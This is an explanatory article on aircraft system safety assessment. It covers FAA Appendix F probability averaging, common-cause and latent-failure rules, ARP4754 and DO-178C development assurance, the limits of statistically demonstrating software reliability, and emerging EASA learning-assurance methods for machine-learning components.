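The FAA describes the averaging in Appendix F of its circular. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the appendix is mathematically incoherent. The article's author says he helped write the latest edition of ARP4761. The circular's text supports his main point.

In words, the FAA correctly asks for the mean of the probabilities on each flight in the relevant period. But the formula for an element whose state is unknown at the start of a flight divides only the probability that the element has failed by the end of one flight by the number of flights. It doesn't specify which flight.

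Suppose the flight in question is the last one before B's check. With 100 hours between checks, there are 40 flights, and the formula gives 10⁻⁴ ÷ 40 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 hours, there are 400 flights, and the result is the same, 10⁻³ ÷ 400 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. This is the chance that B breaks during any one flight, but the assessment requires the chance that B is already broken, which averages about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the shorter interval and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the longer one.

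The calculation no longer includes the check interval, although the FAA explains in the preceding step that the probability grows with the number of flights during the latency period. If an analyst multiplied the formula's result by A's failure rate, both designs would appear to have a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The design with 1,000-hour checks would appear to be 40 times below the limit, when its probability is actually five times the limit.

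MathPages also claims that applicants cannot use the published appendix to show compliance. That goes too far, because the written instruction is clear, the preceding step gives usable formulas for each flight, and applicants may propose another method. The FAA refers readers to ARP4761 for more detail, but MathPages argues that an example there has a similar weakness, because it calculates how often a latent combination arises rather than how likely it is to be present.

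### Where the failure rates come from

A failure modes and effects analysis works from the bottom up, whereas the fault tree works from the top down. Engineers ask how each part of a system could fail, how the failure would affect the system and the aeroplane, and whether anyone would notice. They list the failure modes with their effects and, where needed, their rates, which supply the events at the bottom of the tree. For channel A, the analysis might attribute 6 × 10⁻⁶ of the hourly failure rate to electronics, 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the motor and 10⁻⁶ to wiring and connectors. It would also establish that B's failures are latent.

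Engineers who know the equipment judge the failure modes, and the applicant must justify the data to the authority. The FAA expects failure rates for mature equipment, after early defects have appeared and before parts wear out. It prefers service records of the same or similar components in a similar environment. Parts that wear out may need fixed replacement times, because a constant failure rate would not describe how they fail.

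The FAA accepts that engineers cannot feasibly examine every failure mode of every part in a modern microcircuit. Engineers instead analyse failures of functions, such as the loss of a command signal, and make cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing detail. For example, if only some of the electronic failures in channel A would stop the elevators, the analyst can assume that all of them would.

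This kind of analysis tends to cover only the dominant failure modes, and a rare one may matter more. The FAA cites an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal that prevents the monitor from detecting the fault. The fault tree can help by showing engineers where an obscure failure would defeat an otherwise fail-safe design.

### When one fault disables both channels

The calculation so far has assumed that A's failures have nothing to do with B's. Now suppose that 1 per cent of A's failures also disable B, perhaps because a short circuit in A sends excessive voltage through a shared power supply:

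10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This contribution alone is a hundred times the limit and two hundred times the average calculated for independent failures with 100-hour checks. More frequent checks would not help, since B could pass a test just before take-off and still fail with A an hour later. A more reliable B would not help either, so the designers have to break the connection between the channels.

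Statistics alone could hardly establish that they have succeeded. The shared contribution falls to 10⁻⁹ only if no more than one in 10,000 of A's failures disables B. To be 95 per cent confident of that, engineers would need to observe about 30,000 failures of A, none of which disabled B. At A's failure rate, this would take three billion flight hours.

Analysts use three common-cause analyses to look for physical and organisational links between failures that the fault tree treats as independent. They work from the tree's independence assumptions, the installation drawings and the aeroplane itself.

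- Zonal safety analysis examines each area of the aeroplane for equipment that could interfere with its neighbours, and for routing or maintenance mistakes. It might find that the cables for A and B run through the same clamp, where they could chafe together.
- Particular risk analysis covers events that begin outside the systems concerned, such as a fire, a bird strike, lightning or leaking fluid. A fragment from a burst tyre might cut the wiring of both channels.
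- Common mode analysis checks whether events that the fault tree combines are really independent, given possible errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. It might find the same defective component in A and B.

The results are design changes or evidence that the separation is adequate. Engineers make the initial judgement, and the applicant has to document its precautions for the authority. The FAA puts the burden of proof on the applicant by defining a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent.

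The definition matters because the rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. If the designers reduced the shared fault to one in 100 million of A's failures, its calculated rate would be 10⁻¹³ per hour, far below the limit, but the design would still not comply. The ban protects against relying on numbers that look precise but rest on untested assumptions.

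The exceptions are narrow. An applicant may disregard a failure mode if "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the FAA does not accept a probabilistic argument for this. An applicant also does not have to combine a single failure with operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. Finally, the FAA allows a single failure to disable a non-redundant system that protects against an outside event, such as the fire detection and suppression system in a cargo compartment, if the loss meets the criteria for a major failure condition.

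### Limits on hidden failures

An average can hide periods of high risk. If B has failed, only A prevents a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the usual limit, until the next check. According to the FAA, its regulations before 2024 did not prevent the certification of an aeroplane in which a latent failure needed only one more failure to cause an accident.

The new rule requires the applicant to eliminate, as far as practical, latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, and to minimise how long any remaining ones last. For B, the FAA would first want a monitor that warned the crew. The monitor would need its own analysis, because it can fail too. If a monitor were impractical, the FAA would prefer a self-test at power-up or before the first flight of the day to a maintenance check at long intervals. At ten flight hours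 a day, a daily test would reduce the end-of-interval figure to 10⁻¹⁰.

To check a latent failure against the circular's optional limit of 1 in 1,000, the applicant multiplies the failure's rate by its exposure time. The FAA will accept a longer exposure time if meeting the limit would involve invasive work on the flight line. Mechanics might make mistakes there that they would avoid in a workshop, and checking too often could reduce safety.

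A and B must also meet the rule's stricter conditions for catastrophes that need only two failures. The applicant would have to show that adding a monitor or a third channel is impractical. Channel A's failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour just meets the requirement that catastrophe remain remote once B has failed. The rule also limits the probability that B has failed to 1 in 1,000. That probability reaches 1 in 10,000 with checks every 100 hours and exactly 1 in 1,000 with checks every 1,000 hours. The design with 1,000-hour checks satisfies both numerical limits on latent failures but is still unacceptable, because its average probability of catastrophe, 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, is too high.

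Conversely, a design can meet the overall limit and still be non-compliant. In an FAA example, a fault tree has seven combinations of failures and assumes flights of two and a half hours. The probabilities add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the overall limit, but the FAA marks three of the combinations as non-compliant. One includes a latent failure with a probability of 4 in 1,000. The other two share a latent failure, after which either of two active failures would cause the catastrophe, at a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. One of the active failures has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour and would have been acceptable by itself, but the FAA adds the two rates because the people on board face both risks at once.

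Garmin persuaded the FAA to drop the general duty to eliminate or minimise a latent failure where the system would meet its targets even with that failure already present. The elevator design does not qualify, since A alone would not be enough. With a third independent channel that failed at 10⁻⁵ per hour and that the crew could check before every flight, the calculation without B would be:

10⁻⁵ per hour × (10⁻⁵ per hour × 2.5 hours) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

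B would then be extra protection, and the FAA would not need to limit how long a failure of B could stay hidden. EASA's specification lacks this exclusion, but the FAA does not expect the difference to matter much, because assuming that a failure has already happened is cautious.

### Pilots, mechanics and uncertain numbers

Suppose B does not take over automatically, and a pilot has to switch it on. The fault tree would not include a probability that the pilot forgets, because the FAA lets the analyst assume success for actions that pass a review. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists do this review, and may need a simulator or a flight test to confirm their conclusions. They must also consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing.

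The assumption that the pilot succeeds can matter more than the hardware. If pilots failed to switch on B once in every thousand failures of A, catastrophes would occur at this rate:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is ten times the limit and twenty times the calculated average for 100-hour checks. The FAA does not explain in the circular why it considers error rates for people unfeasible, but a likely reason is that people have no constant failure rate. A pilot may respond correctly to a single warning in clear weather but miss the same warning among several others on a night approach. Leaving out the number at least avoids false precision. In the current circular, the FAA puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times, as Congress instructed in 2020.

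The method treats mechanics similarly. The calculation for B assumes that they perform each check properly. If a mechanic overlooks a failed B once, the exposure time doubles to 200 hours, and so does the end-of-interval figure. The applicant must account for reasonably anticipated maintenance errors through the design of the task and the equipment, rather than by assigning an error rate.

Even the hardware figures are uncertain. If both channels fail three times as often as the analyst assumed, the average for 100-hour checks rises ninefold, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, and exceeds the limit. Estimates of the probabilities of outside conditions can vary far more. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA lists a probability of 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, a 2,500-fold difference. Multiplying a failure rate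 by one figure rather than the other could change whether a design meets the limit.

This uncertainty is one reason the FAA wants engineering judgement alongside the calculation. If applicants cannot validate an assumption that decides the outcome, they should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold anyway. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, had recommended guidance of this kind for designs with new technology, and the FAA included it in the circular.

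As in its earlier circulars, the FAA may accept an entirely qualitative case for very simple and conventional installations. It may also accept one for a complex system that closely resembles an approved one, but the applicant must then show that the earlier design complies, which usually requires access to all its design data. This favors established manufacturers over newcomers, who have no approved designs of their own.

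### The final assessment and the 2023 revision

Once the design is complete, engineers repeat the analysis in a system safety assessment. They use the final drawings, updated fault trees and failure rates, the common-cause findings and the test results. For the elevators, the assessment would record that losing both channels is catastrophic, along with the calculated probability, the reasons A and B are independent, and any crew action the result depends on. The applicant's engineers check that the result meets the requirements set at the start, and the authority then decides whether the evidence shows compliance.

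The assessment also creates obligations for airlines. If the result depends on checking B every 100 hours, the manufacturer proposes the check as a certification maintenance requirement. A committee of experts reviews these proposals, and the checks it selects go into the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations. Because failure rates are uncertain, the FAA allows minor adjustments to the check intervals and, in exceptional cases, short-term extensions.

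An aircraft safety assessment then considers the systems together. The loss of one electrical supply might disable an elevator channel, some cockpit displays and part of the braking system. Each system's own assessment could find the effect tolerable, but the crew would have to deal with all three failures at once. SAE International introduced the concept of aircraft-level assessment in 1996, and the 2023 revision develops it with preliminary and final assessments of the whole aircraft.

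The revision also added cascading effects analysis, which starts with one failure and traces its consequences from one system to the next. A short circuit in channel A, for example, might overload a generator, whose protection then cuts off power to B and other equipment. This method differs from common-cause analysis, which checks whether failures that look separate share an origin.

Model-based safety analysis is the other main addition. Engineers build a formal model of the system and its possible failures, and software finds the combinations of failures that lead to a failure condition. This can help when a system has too many states for people to draw a reliable fault tree by hand, but the results are only as good as the model. If the model leaves out the power supply that A and B share, the software will treat them as independent too. The FAA's outline of the process includes aircraft-level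 assessment and cascading effects analysis but does not mention model-based analysis. *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, from the engineering software vendor Jama Software, adds that the revision changed where manufacturers document the development assurance levels they assign.

ARP4761A also applies when a manufacturer changes an existing design, while two other SAE documents, ARP5150A and ARP5151A, cover aeroplanes already in service. If the manufacturer later moves B's cables, it must consider how the move affects the original safety assessment. For a small change, the FAA may accept a simple statement that the assessment still applies, but a change that brings the cables of A and B together would mean reassessing whether A and B can fail independently.

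## How SAE ARP4754 deals with design errors that have no failure rate

Two elevator channels with separate cables and power supplies can still fail in the same second if both run the same faulty software. Suppose a programmer enters the wrong airspeed limit in one line of code, and the manufacturer loads that line into both channels of every aeroplane of the type. An engineer has no failure rate or exposure time to enter in the fault tree for this mistake, because the line was wrong before the first flight and will produce the same wrong command whenever the conditions that trigger it arise.

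Manufacturers deal with design errors through development assurance. SAE's ARP4754 explains how to match the rigor of that work to the harm an error could do.

### Why component data cannot supply the number

Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describes a program as either correct or incorrect against its specification, with nothing in it that can wear out. Its failures still appear random because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. In that sense software does have a failure rate in service, which depends on how often the aeroplane meets the triggering conditions. But nobody can look up that rate in component records, because no other product contains quite the same mistake.

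Engineers also cannot build a safety margin into software as they would into a beam. A beam that holds twice its working load will hold the working load, but a program that behaves properly at 200 and 202 knots may still fail at 201. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, traced the difficulty to this lack of continuity and the lack of any identifiable stress that causes failure. They also rejected building the same function in hardware instead, because if the function is equally complex, the hardware will be about as hard to check for design errors.

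The FAA therefore separates errors from failures. Its circular defines an error as a mistake by a crew member, a mechanic or a developer. An error may cause a failure or change a failure's effects, but it is not itself a failure. The applicant still has to consider errors in requirements, design and implementation.

Mistakes in requirements are particularly hard to catch, because every part may work exactly as specified and testing against the requirements will not reveal one that is missing. Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, surveyed accidents of this kind for the FAA. In one, near Learmonth in Australia in 2008, a faulty air data unit on a Qantas A330 sent spikes of false data about the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight control system acted on the data and pitched the nose down abruptly. Fifty-three people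 went to hospital, twelve of them with serious injuries. The unit's fault was an ordinary failure, but Wilkinson and colleagues suggested that the flight control system may also have had a design error, because it did not adequately check whether the incoming data were reasonable.

### Assurance levels for functions and items

For a simple system, developers can test every case and inspect the result directly. The FAA accepts this, but notes that for integrated or complex systems it may be impossible to identify all the states or impractical to run all the tests. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. In 1998 an FAA advisory working group was concerned that techniques suited to conventional systems might not cover highly integrated ones. The FAA now accepts ARP4754 as a guideline for development assurance,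 along with two RTCA documents, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

ARP4754 starts from the severity classes in the functional hazard assessment. It assigns each function a function development assurance level according to how severe the effects of its failure could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. This level governs the work on the function's requirements. Each piece of software or electronic hardware that carries out the function then gets an item development assurance level on the same scale. Engineers also use the terms "design assurance level" and, for software, "software level" (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*).

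The work has two main parts. In validation, engineers check whether the requirements are complete and correct, including new ones that emerge as the systems interact. In verification, they check that the design meets those requirements. The FAA also expects them to verify that the design keeps a fault in one system from spreading to others. At higher levels, the developer has to produce more evidence, and people who did not do the original work have to check more of it.

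Redundancy can lower an item's level. Loss of all pitch control is catastrophic, so a single program that runs both elevator channels must be Level A. If the channels have independently developed software, ARP4754 lets the manufacturer develop both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C if an error in the Level C channel could by itself have no worse than a major effect. The lower levels are acceptable because losing all pitch control would then take two separate errors at the same time.

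This relief does not apply to a channel in which an error could by itself push the nose fully down. That channel stays at Level A, since a healthy second channel would not prevent the accident. The relief also depends on which parts of the work are independent. Two teams working from the same faulty requirement may write different programs that behave wrongly in the same way, so separate programming lowers the item levels but leaves the work on the shared requirement at Level A.

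### From a level to a list of objectives

DO-178C, which RTCA completed in 2011 and EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C, converts the software level into objectives. The developer must show, for example, that the software requirements agree with the system requirements, that the code agrees with the design, and that the tests cover the requirements. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* calls on the applicant to satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level and to produce the records that demonstrate it. Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, gives these counts:

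| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives to meet with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Other commonly used tables have the same totals but give 30, 18, 5 and 2 in the last column, three fewer at each level from A to D. For verification, "with independence" means that someone other than the item's developer checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. In both versions, Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independence for twelve more.

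One of the two extra objectives concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the standby channel takes over if the main channel has failed and the aeroplane is either airborne or accelerating for take-off. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make the whole decision come out both true and false, which two tests can do. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. The other extra objective covers code added by the compiler that nobody can trace to what the programmer wrote.

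Even Level A test coverage includes only the conditions in the code. Suppose the standby channel should also take over during landing, but the requirements and the code both omit this. The tests can reach full coverage without exposing the omission, so someone has to notice it when reviewing the requirements.

### How long a test would have to run

An obvious alternative is to run the finished software and count its failures. Assume that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a test reproduces real operation for N hours without one. The probability of such a clean run is e^(−λN). To be 95 per cent confident about the rate, the tester finds the value of λ at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

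e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ N

A thousand clean hours therefore support only a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 per hour. For the aviation limit:

N ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours

This would take about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand, and one failure would spoil the result.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer begins with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is:

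T ÷ (T + t)

After running for any length of time without failure, the program thus has an even chance of lasting as long again. To give it even odds of surviving another billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion without failure. An observer who starts out with strong confidence needs less testing, but that confidence must have some other basis. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

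Correcting mistakes found during testing improves reliability less and less, because the mistakes that cause failures most often are found first. In data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the testing time needed to reach a given mean time to failure was 22 times that mean after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. A correction can also introduce a new mistake of any severity, so the corrected program has to run further to rebuild confidence in it.

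Butler and Finelli extrapolated such improvement to the levels that aviation needs, using data from an experiment in which testers removed mistakes one by one from six programs. They assumed that the early trend would continue indefinitely. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, the testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find just the last necessary mistake.

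Software that acts rarely needs less testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only about sixteen days of testing. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, and its designers cannot choose a slower rate to shorten the testing.

Computers are much faster than they were in 1993. If a manufacturer had a thousand simulators, each running the software a thousand times faster than real time, three billion hours of testing would take about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledged that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but argued that other doubts then dominate. The simulated flights may leave out the unusual combination of events that matters, or the program that judges each answer may be wrong. At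 a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, even a small chance of such a flaw outweighs the confidence gained from the extra hours.

### Separately written versions

Hardware engineers reach 10⁻⁹ by combining parts that fail independently, so several researchers proposed doing the same with software. Separate teams write versions from one specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one execution per second, the system's probability of failure would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Unless the failures are assumed to be independent, that hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

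In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs. They failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level. This is partly because programmers make some of the same mistakes. Some inputs are also harder than others to handle correctly, so a failure by one version is a sign that the input is difficult and that another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate.

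No feasible experiment can show whether better-written versions would fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so if they were independent, they would fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

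Littlewood and Strigini accepted that diverse versions improve reliability, though by much less than independence implies. The experiments therefore support the credit ARP4754 gives for a second, separately developed channel to some extent, but they cannot show that two Level B channels are as safe as one at Level A. The engineers who wrote ARP4754 based that equivalence on judgement, without multiplying any probabilities.

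### Starting from confidence that there is no fault

The most promising reply to the statistical argument is to estimate the probability that a program has no dangerous mistake, instead of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back in 2011, called this the "probability of perfection". They observed that good development practice aims to avoid and remove mistakes altogether, so it is evidence about this probability but provides little evidence about any particular failure rate above zero.

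Conservative Bayesian inference, which they and colleagues at City, University of London have developed, builds on such partial beliefs. The assessor states, for instance, how confident they are that the program is free of dangerous faults. The mathematics then assumes the worst about everything the assessor left unstated. Let p be the confidence that no fault exists and T the number of failure-free hours. If there is a fault after all, the most damaging rate for it is around 1 ÷ T, since a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test and a much lower one would do little harm. When p is high, the probability of failure in the next hour is then at most roughly:

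0.37 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × T)

The illustrative calculations below apply this to a limit of 10⁻⁹. The first row uses the earlier Bayesian formula for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 10⁹ | 114,000 years |
| 90% | 4 × 10⁷ | 4,500 years |
| 99% | 4 × 10⁶ | 420 years |
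| 99.99% | 4 × 10⁴ | 4 years |

Testing is practical only if the assessor is already almost certain. Lower confidence still looks useful over the whole life of a fleet. If assessors are rightly 90 per cent confident that no dangerous fault exists, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the fleet will never suffer the failure, however long it flies. A hardware failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has about the same chance of never occurring in 100 million hours. On this reasoning, development assurance might satisfy the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" without anyone demonstrating a failure rate.

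The remaining 10 per cent is more troubling than it would be for hardware, though, because if there is a fault, it is in every aeroplane of the type and could cause several accidents before anyone understood it. The assessor also still has to justify the 90 per cent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed a study of how accurate such judgements are, which suggests that the evidence was still missing more than twenty years after the original argument.

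Others have questioned whether the software itself must be so reliable. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics, but argues that a software failure does not always lead to an accident, because the crew may recover or a simpler backup may take over. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s similarly barred designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to supply the rest of the protection. Such restraint is hard to maintain, however. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

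### What a Level A label claims

When a manufacturer describes software as Level A, it claims to have met the 71 objectives, with independent checks where DO-178C requires them, but not to have shown that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Tables of the levels, including Rapita's, often print 10⁻⁹ next to Level A. That number is the target for the failure condition to which the software could contribute, not a measured failure rate for the software.

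RTCA's committees deliberately set no numerical requirements for software errors. In the 1985 edition of DO-178, they reported that they had looked for a way to set them and had found no method trustworthy enough. DO-178C takes the same position on models that predict reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its conclusion that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

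Analysts therefore calculate the probability of hardware failures but leave out software errors, in effect giving them a probability of zero. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the figure of 10⁻⁹ came from an analysis of risk, it should apply to failures from every cause, including design. Their objection has some force because British regulators derived the figure from accidents that presumably included some caused by bad design.

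The conversion is also missing outside aviation. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns numerical ranges to its "safety integrity levels" and recommends development practices for each level. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers who depend on the standard still did not agree on how much reliability they could claim from following those practices.

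This weakens the division in which the regulator sets the target and industry writes the method. The regulator can compare a calculated probability of hardware failure with its own target, but it has no such result for software, so the list of objectives largely determines how much risk is acceptable. The regulator can accept or reject the list, but a committee with many industry members writes it. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, reports that the committee set out to revise the previous edition "without raising the bar", which was a decision about acceptable risk as well as method.

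### Whether rigour can stand in for probability

Pothon, whose account had reviewers from Airbus and the software company AdaCore, defends the earlier edition, saying that it struck an appropriate balance between the effort of compliance and the resulting confidence, and that two decades of use had shown the value of its basic principles. Other defenders argue that the committees were right not to ask for a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, since nobody can provide one. Some practitioners go further and say that assigning any probability to design faults tempts people to delude themselves, although many of these practitioners are also dissatisfied with current practice and want better assurance methods.

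This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the number. An applicant would have to base it on assumptions that nobody could check, and the authority would learn little from it. Reviews, traceable requirements and independent checks at least address known ways of making mistakes. The defence gives less support for the claim that these particular objectives, in these quantities, are enough. RTCA's committee published a rationale for each objective in a companion document, DO-248C. But by Pothon's account, the committee finished it too late to help settle the debates over DO-178C. The rationale also gives reasons why each objective should help, but doesn't measure whether it does.

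Littlewood and Strigini make that gap their main criticism. Industry has built safety-critical software for decades without systematically recording how well the methods worked. For example, nobody collects figures on how often a property that developers have formally "proved" turns out to be false. Choosing between two sets of practices means asking which would lead to fewer accidents, and in their view that is a question about probability even if nobody writes down a number. They also fear that when compliance is enough for approval, companies have little incentive to find out how well their methods work.

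Their 1993 paper shows how much a record of success could establish. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Eight earlier products, all successful, would justify 90 per cent confidence in a new one, the level that gave good results over the life of a fleet. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take 9,998 successes without a failure. The earlier products would have to be similar to the new one, and each would need enough time in service to show that it was as reliable as required. There is no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are, so it is unclear whether success with an automatic landing system should count towards confidence in a flight control system.

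Engineers may now be able to make some of the missing measurements. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A standard that has to work for all projects is therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) discusses what regulators and insurers should do about expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents and are "so often wrong". He does not attribute these errors to wickedness. Better evidence would have to come largely from manufacturers' records of faults found after certification, which they have commercial reasons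 to keep private.

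## How aviation is bringing machine learning under the same targets

Aircraft designers want to use machine learning for tasks that conventional software does badly, such as picking out a runway through haze. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and predicting efficient flight paths as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Instead of writing rules, the developer gives an algorithm many examples, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match them.

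Regulators have not relaxed the targets for learned components. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A system with a learned component still goes through a functional hazard assessment, and its failure conditions keep their severity classes. But the method has to change, because the development assurance engineers use for software doesn't work on a trained model.

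### Why tracing code to requirements fails

Under DO-178C, the developer connects every piece of code to a requirement. Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. It multiplies and adds the image's brightness values, using perhaps millions of stored numbers, called weights, set during training. The code for this arithmetic may be short and correct. A single image probably runs nearly every line of it, so a developer could reach full test coverage with a few pictures and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a wet runway at dusk. That depends on the weights, and nobody can identify which ones carry out the requirement.

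Detailed requirements are also hard to write. An engineer can specify that the system must find the runway, but not what every runway looks like, pixel by pixel. Training examples replace some of the detailed requirements, so a gap in them does the same damage as a missing requirement.

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked on this problem together since 2019. They began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examined why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise finds that DO-178 and DO-200B, a standard for aeronautical data, are insufficient.

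The two groups are now drafting a new standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, shows that they want to change little of the existing system. They group the trained model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent". Outside the constituent, ARP4754 and ARP4761 apply as before. The sensors and processors that support the model fail at random like other hardware, so engineers can give them ordinary failure rates.

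### Learning assurance step by step

EASA calls the work inside the boundary learning assurance. The applicant starts by declaring the conditions in which the component will operate. For the runway network, these might be daylight, paved runways at least 30 metres wide, an approach angle between 2.5 and 4 degrees, and no more than light rain. EASA regards this operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary on a personal website of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper. An investigator may be unable to say which rule produced an answer, but can check whether the aeroplane was within the declared conditions. The system also needs a way to detect that it has left the domain, which is easy for runway width but much harder for a film of dirt on the lens.

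The domain determines what data the developer needs. EASA expects the developer to control how the data are collected, selected and labelled, and to show that they represent real operation. Covering the domain is difficult even for a narrow task. If ten features of the scene matter and each can take four values, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. A million images spread at random would leave more than a third of the combinations with no image, and real images are less evenly spread, because all the images from one approach show the same runway in the same weather. Labels need checking too. If a surveying mistake puts a runway ten metres from its true position, the network will learn the wrong position and then pass any test that uses the same survey.

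The developer typically uses one part of the data to adjust the weights, another to choose between candidate models, and a third for the final test. The test images should come from different flights from the training images, and preferably different runways, since otherwise they may be near copies of images the network has learned from. The developer also has to record which data and settings produced the model, because retraining with different ones creates a different component.

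The developer first verifies the trained model on the images kept aside, measuring how often the network is wrong and whether blur, glare or electronic noise changes its answers. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, studied how to show that a model will cope with unfamiliar data and withstand disturbances, and that its data are complete and representative. After these tests, the developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's own computer and verifies it again, since the conversion may round the weights and change borderline answers. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and the learning, which makes a W.

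Monitoring continues after the aeroplane enters service. EASA wants authorities to ask how an applicant will detect declining performance, misuse, cyber threats and "data drift", in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data. For example, if airports replaced their runway lamps with a type that looks different on camera, the same network that passed every test would begin to make mistakes. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, has said continuous safety assessment in service would support an AI-based traffic detection system that the agency might certify early in 2026.

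None of these steps produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. According to mefby, EASA acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims to bound the uncertainty instead. The rest of the safety case has to come from the system around the model.

### A fallible component inside a system that meets the target

EASA's second concept paper includes, as an example, a visual landing system from Daedalean, a Swiss company. According to AIN (2024), the system uses a high-resolution camera, and EASA puts it in Level 1A, the class in which AI adds to what pilots perceive and pilots make the decisions. The calculation below uses invented error rates and assumes that an autopilot follows the network's guidance to the runway, which gives the network more authority than it has in Daedalean's system.

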